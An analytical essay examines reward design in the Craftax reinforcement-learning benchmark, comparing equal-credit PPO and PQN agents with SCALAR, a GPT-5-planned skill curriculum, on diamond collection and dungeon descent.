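Collecting a diamond still earns one point in Craftax, the same as collecting a sapling, while making a diamond sword earns three. For a trainer who wants diamonds, a smaller share of the available reward serves that goal in Craftax than in Craftax-Classic. The diamond and its nine prerequisites account for 10 of the 22 points in Craftax-Classic (45%), but only 10 of 226 in Craftax (about 4%).

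If a trainer wants an agent to reach the bottom floor, the tiers suit that goal better than equal rewards, because the reward for entering a floor rises from three points near the surface to eight near the end. But the tiers also reward feats that may not be necessary, such as learning a particular spell. An achievement's difficulty doesn't determine whether the goal requires it. Collecting wood is easy, for example, but an agent can't get the diamond without it. Someone therefore has to specify the goal before the weights can reflect it.

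### How a high total can hide a failed goal

Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent in Craftax-Classic unlocks 20 achievements in every episode, collects a diamond in 35.4% of episodes and eats a plant in 23.9%. Leaving out the health term, it earns

(20 + 0.354 + 0.239) / 22 = 93.6%

of the available points. It also fails to find a diamond in almost two episodes out of three. The Crafter score is hardly more revealing here, at 89.5%. Because it averages over all 22 achievements, raising the diamond rate from 35.4% to 100% would lift it only to 93.8%.

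In 2024, Matthews and colleagues reported that PPO earned about 90% of the maximum reward on Craftax-Classic after a billion frames, and described the game as convincingly solved. An agent that never collected a diamond or ate a plant, but always unlocked the other 20 achievements, would earn 90.9%. Those two were the weak points in their detailed results, which come from PPO-RNN. The agent collected diamonds "somewhat reliably" and ate plants very rarely. They acknowledged that it had not solved the game in the sense of completing every achievement reliably.

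Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent without memory on the same game for 100 billion frames, a hundred times longer. The last column of the table gives the average of the agent's 22 success rates.

| Frames | Diamond | Eat plant | Iron pickaxe | Iron sword | Share of achievement points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.7% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 45.8% | 79% |
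| 1 billion | 14.9% | 3.3% | 74.4% | 90.1% | 87% |
| 10 billion | 30.5% | 20.3% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 92% |
| 100 billion | 41.7% | 52.8% | 94.4% | 100% | 94% |

Between one billion and 100 billion frames, the agent's share of points rose by only 7 percentage points, while its diamond rate almost tripled. Judged by its total alone, the agent would have looked nearly finished throughout.

At one billion frames, the agent made an iron sword in 90.1% of episodes but an iron pickaxe in only 74.4%. It often had enough iron for one tool and made the sword, which doesn't help it collect a diamond. A pickaxe earns the same point and lets the agent earn another by collecting a diamond, so this looks like incomplete learning rather than the best policy under equal credit. The gap had almost closed by ten billion frames, and the steady rise in diamonds also supports this reading.

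These figures come from a single training run. The rates at 100 billion frames are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests a sample of only about 36 episodes, so the diamond rate could easily be off by several percentage points. Naderi and colleagues tested the agent at ten billion frames over 10,000 episodes, and it collected a diamond in 35.0% of them.

### Lava, and the missing penalty for death

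The same test showed another reason for the missing diamonds, unrelated to swords. The agent died by walking into lava in 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes. The rate was 78.0% in episodes with a diamond, when the agent had little left to gain, but it was still 64.2% in episodes without one.

Naderi and colleagues trace this to the health term. A player that dies of hunger or in a fight loses 0.1 reward for each health point it loses, but one that walks into lava ends the episode at once and avoids this penalty. Just before entering the lava, the player was low on food, water or energy in 99.2% of cases, so it would soon have begun to lose health. It still had full health in 57.2% of them.

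Discounting makes this trade sensible under the agent's own reward. The agent trained at γ = 0.99, so even a diamond it is certain to collect 300 frames from now is worth only about 0.05 points now, while losing one health point in the next few frames subtracts nearly 0.1. Hafner's argument that the health term already covers death fails when a death doesn't trigger that term.

Ignorance of the rules seems a less likely explanation. A PPO agent includes a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Naderi and colleagues took game states in which the player was facing a diamond and removed the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both. In 95.6% of cases, the predicted reward was highest when both were present. The test covers only players who had already reached a diamond, so it doesn't show that the agent knew how to search for one.

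When the researchers trained another agent with a two-point penalty for dying, it stopped walking into lava and became significantly better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. This was again a single run, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, followed a shorter schedule than the original agent's, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement. But the new agent improved while still earning a point for every sword, so a low diamond rate under equal credit can't be blamed on the unneeded achievements alone.

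### The full game remains unsolved

Agents score far lower on the full game than the 90% reached on Craftax-Classic. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best agent as of November 2025 averaged 18% of the maximum reward, and credits the result to work by Hamon from 2024. That is about 41 of the 226 points. An agent could get there by unlocking all 25 basic achievements and about five intermediate ones, though which ones it unlocked can't be determined from the total.

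Reports from 2026 describe the same limits but give no new record. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) states that, as far as its authors knew, no algorithm trained on Craftax had gone beyond the first four of the game's nine levels. People can finish the game. One of its designers, who knew the rules thoroughly and could pause before every move, first completed every achievement in a single run after about five hours of play.

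Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) write in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that completing all the achievements would naturally lead an agent towards winning. But because every existing method has failed, they suggest that part of the problem may be that the achievements are too sparse or too poor a signal to learn from.

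## The diamond test: swords the goal does not need

If rewarding every achievement equally is a poor way to train an agent to find diamonds, rewarding only the steps towards a diamond should work better. Zabounidis and colleagues built SCALAR, a system in which a language model divides a long task into skills and reinforcement learning trains an agent on each one. In Craftax-Classic, SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 46.9% for the best of six agents trained with equal credit for every achievement.

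SCALAR also skipped the swords that the equal-credit agents made in most episodes. The team argues that equal credit made learning "diffuse" by spreading the learning signal over irrelevant tasks such as sword crafting, while SCALAR's learning was focused. But SCALAR differs from the other agents in much more than its reward.

### How SCALAR trains an agent

The language model, GPT-5, reads a tutorial for the game and writes a list of skills, each with one main purpose, such as collecting stone or making an iron pickaxe. For each skill it records what the player gains, needs beforehand and uses up. The amounts take the form a × n + b, where n is the number of items the skill should produce. Collecting n stones requires one wood pickaxe however large n is, so for the pickaxe a is 0 and b is 1.

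A planner then works backwards from the target. If a skill requires an iron pickaxe, the planner finds the skill that makes one, then the skills that supply its materials, and so on until it reaches things the player can do from the start. It orders the skills so that prerequisites come first. Some gains don't last, since a player who walks away from a table is no longer near it. When a skill requires one of these, the planner replaces that requirement with the materials needed to produce it again. In the team's illustration, a table takes four wood, so the requirements for a pickaxe change from two wood, one iron and a nearby table to six wood and one iron.

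GPT-5 proposed 12 skills for the diamond, and eight passed two checks. The agent had to be able to reach the skill's starting conditions, and the skill had to add something new.

PPO then trains the agent on one new skill at a time. The earlier skills bring the player to the starting point, and from there the agent trains on the new skill's reward. Once the agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, training moves on to the next skill. Each skill gets at most 100 million frames, and the diamond skill uses the rest of the billion.

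The team's settings list this threshold as 80%, not 30%. The difference probably matters little for diamonds, because thresholds from 10% to 50% led to similar diamond rates. But the agent must keep improving at earlier skills while it trains on later ones, because eight skills in a row that each had a 30% success rate would all succeed in only about one episode in 15,000.

As soon as the agent first succeeds at a skill, GPT-5 reads the records of ten successful attempts and checks its estimates of the skill's requirements against them. It needs the whole record of each attempt because an agent might start with two pieces of iron, pick up more nearby, and then succeed. The starting inventory alone would make two pieces seem enough. If the requirements change, SCALAR discards the partly trained policy and starts training that skill again. If a skill succeeds in less than 2% of attempts, GPT-5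 reads failed attempts instead and suggests missing prerequisites.

The agent plays and trains without calling GPT-5, which keeps the cost low. All the language-model calls for the team's experiments cost $2.83.

This procedure doesn't rule out swords, so their absence depends on GPT-5's judgement about the route. GPT-5's instructions are to list helpful requirements as well as strictly necessary ones, and to keep a tool on the list unless a recorded attempt proves that the player didn't need it. If GPT-5 had listed a stone sword as useful protection on the way to the diamond, SCALAR would have trained the agent to make one and rewarded it for doing so.

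### The reward code for one skill

GPT-5 also writes the reward for each skill as a short program, following a template. Here is an illustration of what the template gives for collecting iron, with the list of inputs shortened:

```python
def task_reward(inventory_diff, closest_blocks_changes, health_penalty):
    sparse_reward = inventory_diff.iron
    dense_reward = 0.01 * closest_blocks_changes[BlockType.IRON.value]
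    return (sparse_reward
            + (sparse_reward == 0.0) * dense_reward
            + health_penalty)

def task_is_done(inventory, n):
    return inventory.iron >= n
```

The first term is the change in the player's iron since the previous frame, so the player gains one point for each new piece and loses one for each piece used. If the skill requires three pieces and the player turns one into a sword, the player loses a point, whereas equal credit would add a point for the first iron sword.

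The second term applies only in frames where the amount of iron stays the same. It adds 0.01 when the player moves one cell closer to the nearest iron and subtracts 0.01 when the player moves one cell farther away. GPT-5 can choose a smaller number or leave this term out. The third term penalizes losing health. The skill ends when the player has n pieces of iron.

The distance term could have a large effect despite its coefficient of 0.01. The code treats a block that the agent can't see as 30 cells away in each of two directions. If a program adds the two distances together, the total drops from 60 to 5 when a diamond comes into view five cells away, which would earn the agent 0.55 points at once. Whether this happens depends on how GPT-5 filled in the template for that skill. The equal-credit agents earned nothing for a diamond until they collected it.

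### A billion frames under two kinds of reward

The team trained every system for one billion frames in five separate runs, each with a different random seed, and measured success over 256 test episodes. The agents received the inventory, a map of the nearby cells and the positions of the nearest important objects as numbers instead of images.

Four of the six equal-credit agents use PPO. PPO-FC has a plain network without memory, and PPO-RND adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. PPO-RNN and PPO-TRXL have different kinds of memory. TRXL stands for Transformer-XL, a network that can look back over stored observations. The other two agents, one with memory and one without, use PQN, which learns how much reward each action is likely to bring. The main version of SCALAR uses a plain network like PPO-FC's, with some layers reserved for each skill.

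| System | Collect diamond | Eat plant |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-FC | 35.4% | 23.9% |
| PPO-RND | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| PPO-RNN | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| PPO-TRXL | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PQN | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| PQN-RNN | 46.9% | 55.3% |
| SCALAR | 88.2% | 91.7% |
| SCALAR without checkpoints | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| SCALAR without checkpoints or corrections | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| SCALAR-TRXL | 45.0% | 0.0% |

SCALAR's diamond rate is 1.9 times that of PQN-RNN. The team also reports that it is 2.5 times that of the best PPO agent, but they calculated this from PPO-FC's rate of 35.4%. PPO-RNN did better, at 40.9%, so the correct ratio is about 2.2.

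Checkpoints are saved game states that let training start close to the current skill. Removing them left the diamond rate at 88.2%, so they don't explain SCALAR's lead here.

Any occasional sword SCALAR still made on the way to the diamond was probably due to PPO's bonus for varied behaviour, which keeps some probability on every action. SCALAR also drank water and ate cows in fewer episodes than the equal-credit agents did, mostly when survival required it.

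SCALAR pursues one goal at a time, so its diamond and plant results come from training for different goals, while each equal-credit agent had to learn all 22 achievements in its billion frames. The comparison is fair for a trainer who wants only diamonds, but it would be less fair for one who wants both diamonds and plants.

The PPO baseline doesn't look unusually weak. It collected diamonds more than twice as often as Naderi and colleagues' PPO agent did after a billion frames, though they had planned to train their agent a hundred times longer.

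### Nineteen pieces of wood

Rewarding only the prerequisites can also waste effort. Before the corrections, GPT-5's estimates made the player collect 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before looking for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 are enough. The team blames the overestimates on assumptions from Minecraft, such as a recipe that uses three pieces of iron for an iron pickaxe.

SCALAR rewards changes in the inventory, so the agent earned points for the surplus. Equal credit avoids this because it rewards only the first piece of iron in an episode. The second and third pieces are useful only if they lead to something else.

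Without the corrections, the diamond rate fell from 88.2% to 67.3%, and the share of training frames spent on the diamond skill fell from about 75% to about 50%. Both versions used the same language model, learning algorithm and network, so this comparison is the closest the study comes to a controlled test of wasted effort.

The loss has two possible causes. The agent had less practice at finding diamonds, and it had to make a longer trip in every test episode, with more chances to die on the way. Training the wasteful version for 1.5 billion frames would give it about as much diamond practice as the corrected version had. If it still found fewer diamonds, the longer trip would be the likely cause.

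The surplus also gives a rough idea of how many points an agent could lose by making the swords. The three swords together require one piece of iron, plus some coal, wood and stone. The uncorrected version collected two more pieces of iron, ten more wood and six more stone than it needed, and lost 21 points. If the iron caused the whole loss and each piece did equal damage, one extra piece would account for about 10 points, compared with the 53 points by which PPO-FC trails SCALAR.

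This estimate is crude because an agent can make a sword with spare iron or waste its only piece on one, and because equal credit also rewards fighting and planting. Still, the materials for three swords seem unlikely to account for most of the gap.

When the goal was to eat a plant, the corrections added needs instead of removing them. GPT-5 hadn't worked out from the tutorial that the player must stay alive while the plant ripens. The recorded successes revealed needs that the original estimates had left out, and the success rate rose from zero to about 91%.

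### A sword that costs three pieces of iron

The team also changed one recipe at a time and measured the diamond rate again. The middle column below shows the rate for SCALAR with its original estimates, and the last column shows the rate after GPT-5 examined attempts in the changed game.

| Change to the game | PPO | SCALAR, original | SCALAR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
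| Iron pickaxe takes 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe takes 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Iron sword takes 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| Table takes 3 wood | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |

Getting a diamond doesn't require a sword, yet making the sword require more resources reduced PPO's diamond rate from 34.8% to 3.1%. SCALAR's rate stayed at 88.1%. SCALAR hardly ever made an iron sword, so the change left the game practically the same for it.

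How to interpret PPO's drop depends on whether the team retrained it under the new recipe. They don't explicitly say whether they did, but they describe the test as one of adapting to changed rules after training, which suggests they didn't. The results also suggest that PPO kept its old policy. Wood is easy to find, so an agent trained with a pickaxe that needed two pieces of wood should have learned to collect one more. Instead, PPO collected less than half as many diamonds as before.

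An old policy could get stuck trying to make an iron sword. PPO has learned to make one as soon as it has one piece of iron and is standing near a table and a furnace, but under the new recipe this action does nothing. If the agent has no memory and little around it changes, it keeps seeing almost the same situation and choosing the same action. If it chose to make a pickaxe in only one frame in a thousand, it would have about a 26% chance of making one within 300 frames.

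Independent evidence supports the sword-making habit behind this explanation. At a billion frames, the PPO agent of Naderi and colleagues made iron swords more often than iron pickaxes. If the three-iron recipe stopped every run in which the team's PPO agent tried the sword first, and no others, then the agent made the pickaxe first in only about 9% of its diamond runs.

On this reading, the test is evidence of brittleness. Equal credit taught PPO to make a sword on the way to the diamond, and this route failed when the sword recipe changed. Practising something the goal doesn't need made the agent vulnerable to that change. But the test shows little about how many diamonds the agent loses by making swords in the original game, where the recipe works.

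If the team did retrain PPO, the result would be much stronger evidence that the sword reward draws the agent away from diamonds, but it would also be surprising. In the changed game, one piece of iron is enough for a pickaxe but not for a sword, so the agent can no longer spend its first piece on a sword. An agent learning from scratch should find the pickaxe at least as easily as before. Its diamond rate would collapse only if it did something like save up iron for the sword when it could already make the pickaxe.

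Training new PPO agents under the three-iron recipe would show whether the reward itself causes the fall. Blocking the sword action in the old agent would show whether repeated failed attempts cause it.

SCALAR avoided the damage from a change to an item it did not need, but a small mistake about a prerequisite ruined its plan. When the table took three wood instead of two, the original version of SCALAR still collected the old amount and almost never reached a diamond. PPO reached one about as often as before, perhaps because it was already carrying spare wood.

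### Focus or survival

The team bases its argument for focused learning partly on a comparison between PQN-RNN and SCALAR. In the plant task, PQN-RNN survived for about as long as SCALAR but collected far fewer diamonds. The team reasons that since both could survive, the gap in diamonds comes from PQN-RNN spreading its effort over all the achievements.

However, surviving beside a plant is a different skill from surviving a search for diamonds, which takes the player through caves with skeletons and lava. PQN-RNN also uses a different learning algorithm from SCALAR, and it ate a plant in only 55.3% of episodes, compared with SCALAR's 91.7%. The comparison does not control for survival skill well enough to rule out explanations other than focus.

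Elsewhere, the team says the equal-credit agents struggle with diamonds because the Craftax-Classic map is large and searching for a diamond often takes longer than these agents usually survive. This explanation could hold even if the agents never made a sword.

Naderi and colleagues show how the two explanations could be connected. In one episode, their equal-credit agent had unlocked almost everything but the diamond by about frame 300, and it found the diamond at frame 610. Between those frames, the network's prediction of future reward stayed close to zero. They also swapped inventories between early and late game states. In 89.1% of the pairs, the later inventory lowered the predicted reward in both states.

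An agent that has collected most of the easy points therefore has little reward left to earn when it begins the diamond search, which gives it more incentive to walk into lava to avoid health losses. The predicted reward was below zero in 71.84% of the states just before the agent walked into lava.

SCALAR's reward template also has a health penalty, but it doesn't specify what happens when a player walks into lava and dies at once. SCALAR discounts the reward for a distant diamond too, so discounting alone can't explain why it keeps searching successfully. Counting how each kind of agent died would show how much of SCALAR's lead comes from avoiding lava.

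### More frames don't close the gap

Equal credit seems to do more than spread the training frames too thinly, because much longer training should make up for that and did not. The PPO agent of Naderi and colleagues still missed the diamond in more than half its episodes after 100 billion frames. Even if only one frame in 22 had helped it learn about diamonds, that would be about 4.5 billion frames, more than four times SCALAR's entire budget.

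This was a single run, and an agent may learn less from late frames than from early ones. Still, a shortage of frames probably does not fully explain the low rate. A policy stuck in poor behavior, a network that cannot easily retain many skills, or a reward that encourages dying could also keep the rate low for a long time.

The equal-credit agents also show no simple trade-off between unneeded achievements and diamonds. PQN-RNN had the highest rates of both eating plants and collecting diamonds, while PQN without memory ate plants in 19.0% of episodes and never collected a diamond. These agents all had the same reward, yet their diamond rates ranged from 0.0% to 46.9%. The choice of algorithm and memory can therefore affect the diamond rate almost as much as all the differences between PPO-FC and SCALAR combined.

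### A network for each skill

In SCALAR's main version, all the skills share one network layer, which is followed by three separate layers for each skill. PPO-FC has about 2.1 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. SCALAR has between 8.5 and 11.7 million, depending on the number of skills, but uses only about 3 million at a time. The separate layers also protect skills the agent has already learned, because training on iron doesn't overwrite the layers used for wood.

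In their 2026 work on agents that pursue a goal on command, Matthews and colleagues found that a network that had to produce outputs for every goal at once could do worse on some easy goals. They suspect this happened because the network had to find one internal description of the game that suited all the goals. PPO under equal credit has a similar problem, but giving each skill its own layers might reduce it without changing the reward.

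The SCALAR team tried sharing different numbers of layers. Sharing one or two worked better across their tasks than sharing none or all. The version that shares every layer has the same kind of network as PPO-FC but still trains with a reward for one skill at a time. The team writes that it outperforms standard PPO, which would suggest that the sequence of rewards helps even without separate networks.

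They cite their main results table for this claim, but it has no row for that version. Even with a number, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of removing sword rewards, because the agent would still have GPT-5's plan, a training order from easy skills to hard ones, and possibly the extra reward for approaching ores.

How much SCALAR's approach helps depends on the network. With a transformer, SCALAR-TRXL collected a diamond in 45.0% of episodes, compared with 31.5% for PPO-TRXL. That is a gain of 13.5 points, compared with 52.8 points with a plain network. SCALAR-TRXL also collected diamonds slightly less often than PQN-RNN, an equal-credit agent. Both SCALAR versions reward one skill at a time, so a focused reward alone is not enough to produce an 88% diamond rate.

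The appendix states that the two versions of SCALAR reach similar performance on diamonds, but the main table has them 43 points apart. SCALAR-TRXL's lack of checkpoints can't explain the difference, since the plain version reached 88.2% without them. The team also describes SCALAR's transformer as having four layers and PPO's as having two, so the 13.5-point gain may include an effect of the larger network.

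### The missing baseline

The team treats the goal-directed reward as part of SCALAR's contribution and compares the whole system with the standard way of training on this game. That comparison is useful for choosing between the two systems, but readers can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from no longer rewarding swords, because the team reports no PPO or PQN baseline with a reward only for the diamond or only for the steps leading to it.

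The most useful addition would be PPO-FC with a route-only reward. If it came close to 88%, the choice of rewards would explain most of SCALAR's lead, but if it stayed near 35%, SCALAR's other features would have to explain it. A billion frames take about an hour on a single H100 GPU, so five runs would take about five hours.

A test that rewarded only the diamond would be harder to interpret. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports that a PPO agent rewarded only for a diamond made negligible progress in Craftium, a three-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Such a failure could come from the lack of early rewards, so we would learn little about swords from it.

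The reverse experiment would add the three swords to the list of skills SCALAR must complete before the diamond, while keeping its networks, planner and training method the same. A large fall in the diamond rate would show that the detour itself hurts performance, while a rate near 88% would be evidence against the swords being a major cause of PPO's poor performance.

It would also help if another team repeated the original result, since both existing figures come from the same one. Zabounidis and colleagues reported a diamond rate of 86.3% on Crafter in an earlier version of the work, close to the later 88.2%. Work by Naderi and colleagues offers some outside support for the equal-credit side of the comparison, but it doesn't test SCALAR.

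## The dungeon test: when unneeded fights turn out to help

On the full Craftax game, agents that trained on a broad list of achievements beat SCALAR at entering the dungeon, the first big step underground. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to fighting. Those agents earned points for killing zombies and skeletons, though a player can enter the dungeon without killing either. SCALAR trained only on the skills in its plan, which did not include these fights.

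SCALAR's goal this time was to enter the Gnomish Mines, two floors below the surface. The player first finds a ladder on the surface and climbs down into the dungeon. There, the player must kill eight orcs to unlock the next ladder, then find it and climb down again.

Orcs are tougher than the monsters on the surface. Matthews and colleagues list a zombie as having 5 health points and doing 2 points of damage, while an orc soldier has 7 and does 3. Orc mages attack from a distance, as skeletons do, but have 5 health points instead of 3 and do more damage.

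### How deep each system got

The team again trained every system for a billion frames in five separate runs.

| System | Enter dungeon | Unlock ladder to the mines | Enter mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-FC | 86.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| PPO-RND | 87.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| PPO-RNN | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PPO-TRXL | 96.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PQN | 77.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| PQN-RNN | 92.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCALAR | 58.4% | 35.0% | 9.1% |
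| SCALAR without checkpoints | 58.9% | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| SCALAR without checkpoints or corrections | 22.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SCALAR-TRXL | 85.2% | 34.1% | 8.2% |

All six comparison agents entered the dungeon more often than the main version of SCALAR, and five of them entered it more often than SCALAR-TRXL, but the six almost never got any further.

SCALAR killed eight orcs in about 60% of the episodes in which it entered the dungeon, and PPO-FC did so in about 2%. Eight fights in a row magnify a difference in skill. If the fights were independent and every agent attempted all eight, SCALAR would have survived about 94% of its fights and PPO-FC about 62%. An agent could therefore win most of its fights and still rarely open the ladder.

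Even SCALAR reached the mines in only about a quarter of the episodes in which it unlocked the ladder. It uses its skills in a fixed order, so it starts looking for the way down only after it kills the eighth orc. The team notes that a better agent would search and fight at the same time.

### The case for useful fights

According to the team, an agent that earns a point for killing its first zombie and another for its first skeleton learns to fight, and this skill then helps it survive in the dungeon. SCALAR's route to the dungeon contains no fights. A player can get there without killing anything, so GPT-5 finds no evidence in the records of successful attempts that fighting is required. The main version of SCALAR ended up exploring by running from monsters.

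A modest difference in fighting skill could produce a gap this large. Suppose a player meets three dangerous monsters on its way to the ladder. If it has an 85% chance of surviving each one, it reaches the ladder 61% of the time. At 95%, it gets there 86% of the time.

But the explanation doesn't quite match what the team measured. The game records the achievement as soon as the player enters the dungeon, so surviving longer there can't raise the entry rate. Fighting skill could raise it only by keeping the player alive on the surface, where the zombies and skeletons are. The unneeded skill would still be helping with the goal, but against the same monsters the agent had practised on. If the skill carried over to new enemies, it should have helped in the orc fights, where these agents nearly always failed.

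Earlier results from Matthews and colleagues also complicate the explanation. PPO-RNN, whose success rate against zombies fell during training, entered the dungeon more often than any other agent they compared. It may still have learned to fight early on, but an agent can enter the dungeon often without continuing to kill zombies.

### A longer list of errands

SCALAR also prepares for the orcs with stone tools and arrows before it goes down, whereas a PPO agent can take the ladder whenever it comes across it. The surface of the full game is only 48 by 48 cells, and the team notes that random exploration often leads an agent to the ladder before it dies. If SCALAR passes the ladder while collecting stone, it gets no reward for going down.

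Removing GPT-5's corrections shows how much these unneeded tasks could matter. Without the corrections, SCALAR collects more materials than it needs, and its entry rate falls from 58.9% to 22.9%. Neither version trained on killing zombies. The 36-point drop is larger than the 28-point gap between SCALAR and PPO-FC, and a longer trip on the surface probably accounts for much of the drop.

Some of SCALAR's failures to enter the dungeon may therefore have come from preparing for the orcs. Entering was only a step towards its goal, and an agent that rushes in without tools gets the same credit for entering as one that is prepared.

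### The same disadvantage in two networks

PPO-FC is the natural comparison for the main version of SCALAR, and PPO-TRXL for SCALAR-TRXL. PPO's entry rate was 28.2 points higher than SCALAR's with the plain network and 11.3 points higher with the transformer.

Measured by odds (successes divided by failures), PPO's lead over SCALAR is almost the same with both networks. Its odds are 4.6 times SCALAR's with the plain network and 4.8 times with the transformer, so SCALAR's disadvantage is not specific to the plain network. The gap in success rates is less than half as large with the transformer, but scores near 100% have little room to differ. With the plain network, PPO failed to enter in 13.4% of episodes and SCALAR in 41.6%, about three times as often. With the transformer, they failed in 3.5% and 14.8%, a difference of about four times.

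Still, better fighting is not the only way to raise the entry rate. SCALAR-TRXL, which gets no reward for killing zombies, entered the dungeon in 85.2% of episodes, almost as many as PPO-FC's 86.6%. The team credits the agent's larger network and its memory, which help it search more efficiently. It also uses a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, so a point of reward 500 frames away, roughly the time it takes to enter the dungeon, is worth about 0.61 now instead of 0.007.

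### Restarting from saved states

The main version of SCALAR had another advantage in the dungeon. An agent that spends about 500 frames getting there in every episode gets little practice with orcs. SCALAR skips most of these trips through a method the team calls frontier checkpointing. During training, it runs the earlier skills until the conditions for the new skill first hold, for example when the player is in the dungeon with the right tools, and then saves the complete state of the game. Each new episode then starts from a saved state with 90% probability, and from the beginning otherwise.

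With restarts at least this frequent, more than 60% of training frames went to the skill the agent was currently learning, such as killing orcs. Without restarts, the share was close to zero. But at a restart rate of 99.9%, the agent's success in training was 12 to 18 points higher than in testing, and the team suspects that it had adapted to the few maps it kept seeing.

Removing checkpoints hardly changed how often SCALAR entered the dungeon, but it cut the rate of unlocking the ladder from 35.0% to 11.5% and the rate of entering the mines from 9.1% to 1.3%. Checkpoints account for about 70% of SCALAR's lead over PPO-FC at the ladder and 86% in the mines. PPO-FC never restarted from checkpoints in the dungeon, so a narrower reward can't explain most of this lead. The cause of the rest is uncertain too, because the paper's appendix reports both rates as near zero without restarts, which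 conflicts with the 11.5% in the main table.

SCALAR-TRXL is better evidence for training on one skill at a time. It never used checkpoints, because restoring a game state would also require restoring the network's memory, which the team considered too complex to implement. It still unlocked the ladder in 34.1% of episodes, compared with 0.4% for PPO-TRXL. The appendix puts the transformer's success at killing eight orcs lower, at about 25%, but that is still far above PPO-TRXL's result.

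### What did the comparison agents earn?

The team writes that all the comparison agents earned equal reward for "all 22" achievements, and calls this the standard setup. That is true of Craftax-Classic. The full game lists 67 achievements, and its standard reward gives them unequal points. The comparison agents could have trained on any of three rewards:

| Event | Only the original 22, one point each | All 67, one point each | Standard tiers |
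|---|---|---|---|
| First zombie, first skeleton | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Enter dungeon | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| First orc soldier, first orc mage | 0 | 1 each | 3 each |
| Every further orc | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter mines | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The standard tiers seem the most likely. Zabounidis and colleagues took their PPO agents from the code that Matthews and colleagues released with the game, and they cite that group's work for the setup. The high entry rates are also evidence against the other two rewards. When Matthews and colleagues tried a flat reward of one point, their agents learned to avoid the dungeon. Going down takes a separate action, one of 43, so an agent can't enter just by walking over the ladder. It would be odd for PPO-TRXL to go down in 96.5% of episodes if it earned nothing for doing so. But this is an inference, because Zabounidis and colleagues link to the code for the comparison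 agents but not to the code for their own experiments, where a reader could check the reward.

If the agents did train on the standard tiers, the dungeon result doesn't test equal credit, because entering the dungeon earned three times as much reward as killing a zombie. That alone would have given them a good reason to enter, whatever they had learned from fighting.

The tiers could also explain why the agents stopped there. An agent earns up to six points for its first orc soldier and first orc mage, then nothing for the other six kills it needs. Each hit from an orc soldier subtracts 0.3 through the health term. At a discount factor of 0.99, the three points for entering the mines 200 frames later are worth only 0.4 now. SCALAR, by contrast, had a separate skill for killing eight orcs, with its own reward.

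Discounting can't be the whole explanation, though. PPO-TRXL used a discount factor of 0.999, at which those three points are worth about 2.5, and it still almost never unlocked the ladder. Training a PPO agent with a point for each of the eight orcs would test whether the missing reward was the main obstacle. If only the original 22 achievements counted, the comparison agents had no direct reward for going underground, and their 0.0% in the mines would be weak evidence of what they could learn.

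Another result suggests that these zeros may not be typical. *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, the code the team used as the basis for its PPO-TRXL agent, comes with a report that PPO reached the sewers, one floor below the mines. This conflicts with the team's claim to be the first to report reaching the mines. The PPO run used a transformer with about 5 million parameters, while the shared transformer in SCALAR-TRXL has about 1.2 million. Matthews and colleagues had also reported agents entering the mines in 1% of episodes on modified training maps, though almost never on normal ones. SCALAR may still reach the mines more often than earlier agents did, but some of those agents had reached them.

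### Why GPT-5 found the plant's needs but not the fights

An achievement can help an agent reach its goal without being a prerequisite. SCALAR can discover from its own attempts that some achievements help in this way, and it had its best success with eating a plant.

GPT-5's corrections raised the success rate there from zero to about 91%. SCALAR's episodes lasted around 750 frames on average, longer than the 600 or so that a sapling needs to ripen. Most of the comparison agents died after 250 to 500 frames.

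GPT-5's contribution to the plan is less clear. The team says it was clear from the records that the player needs to sleep, eat and drink, but doing each of these once beforehand wouldn't keep the player alive. When GPT-5 reads failed attempts, it is instructed to suggest items such as a wood sword or stone instead. The agent then has to learn to eat, drink and sleep while it practises the skill. This didn't always work. SCALAR-TRXL followed the same training procedure but never ate a plant. The team suspects that the agent's transformer had trouble learning from such a delayed reward, but has not isolated the cause.

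Fighting is harder to discover in this way. Anyone who survives for 600 frames has to eat and drink, and the records show changes in food and water. But a player can reach the dungeon without meeting a zombie, and the record of that attempt contains no evidence that practice at fighting would have made other attempts safer. GPT-5 is also instructed to correct factual errors when it reads successful attempts, not to judge which requirements would be useful.

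GPT-5 could have made killing a zombie a requirement from the start, since it may list achievements as requirements. However, it is instructed to consider whether a requirement helps the player get from the start of a skill to the end, and killing a zombie gives the player no new tool or material. The benefit is what the network learns from the fight, which SCALAR's descriptions of the game state don't cover.

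An achievement's usefulness can also depend on where the goal ends. SCALAR's player doesn't need torches to enter the mines, and the team treats its occasional torches as a side effect of PPO's bonus for varied behaviour. But according to *CODE-SHARP*, the mines are completely dark, and an agent can't explore them without placing torches. If the goal were to find a diamond there, a reward for placing torches would no longer look like a distraction.

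### How to test whether practice carries over

SCALAR's own skills offer some evidence that practice on one task can help with another. The team varied how often a skill had to succeed before training moved on to the next. The agent killed eight orcs in about 15 to 20% of episodes with a threshold of 10%, and in about 30% with a threshold of 50%. The team thinks the extra practice at entering the dungeon and fighting the first enemies taught the agent to position itself better and look after its health. The threshold made little difference to how often the agent entered the dungeon.

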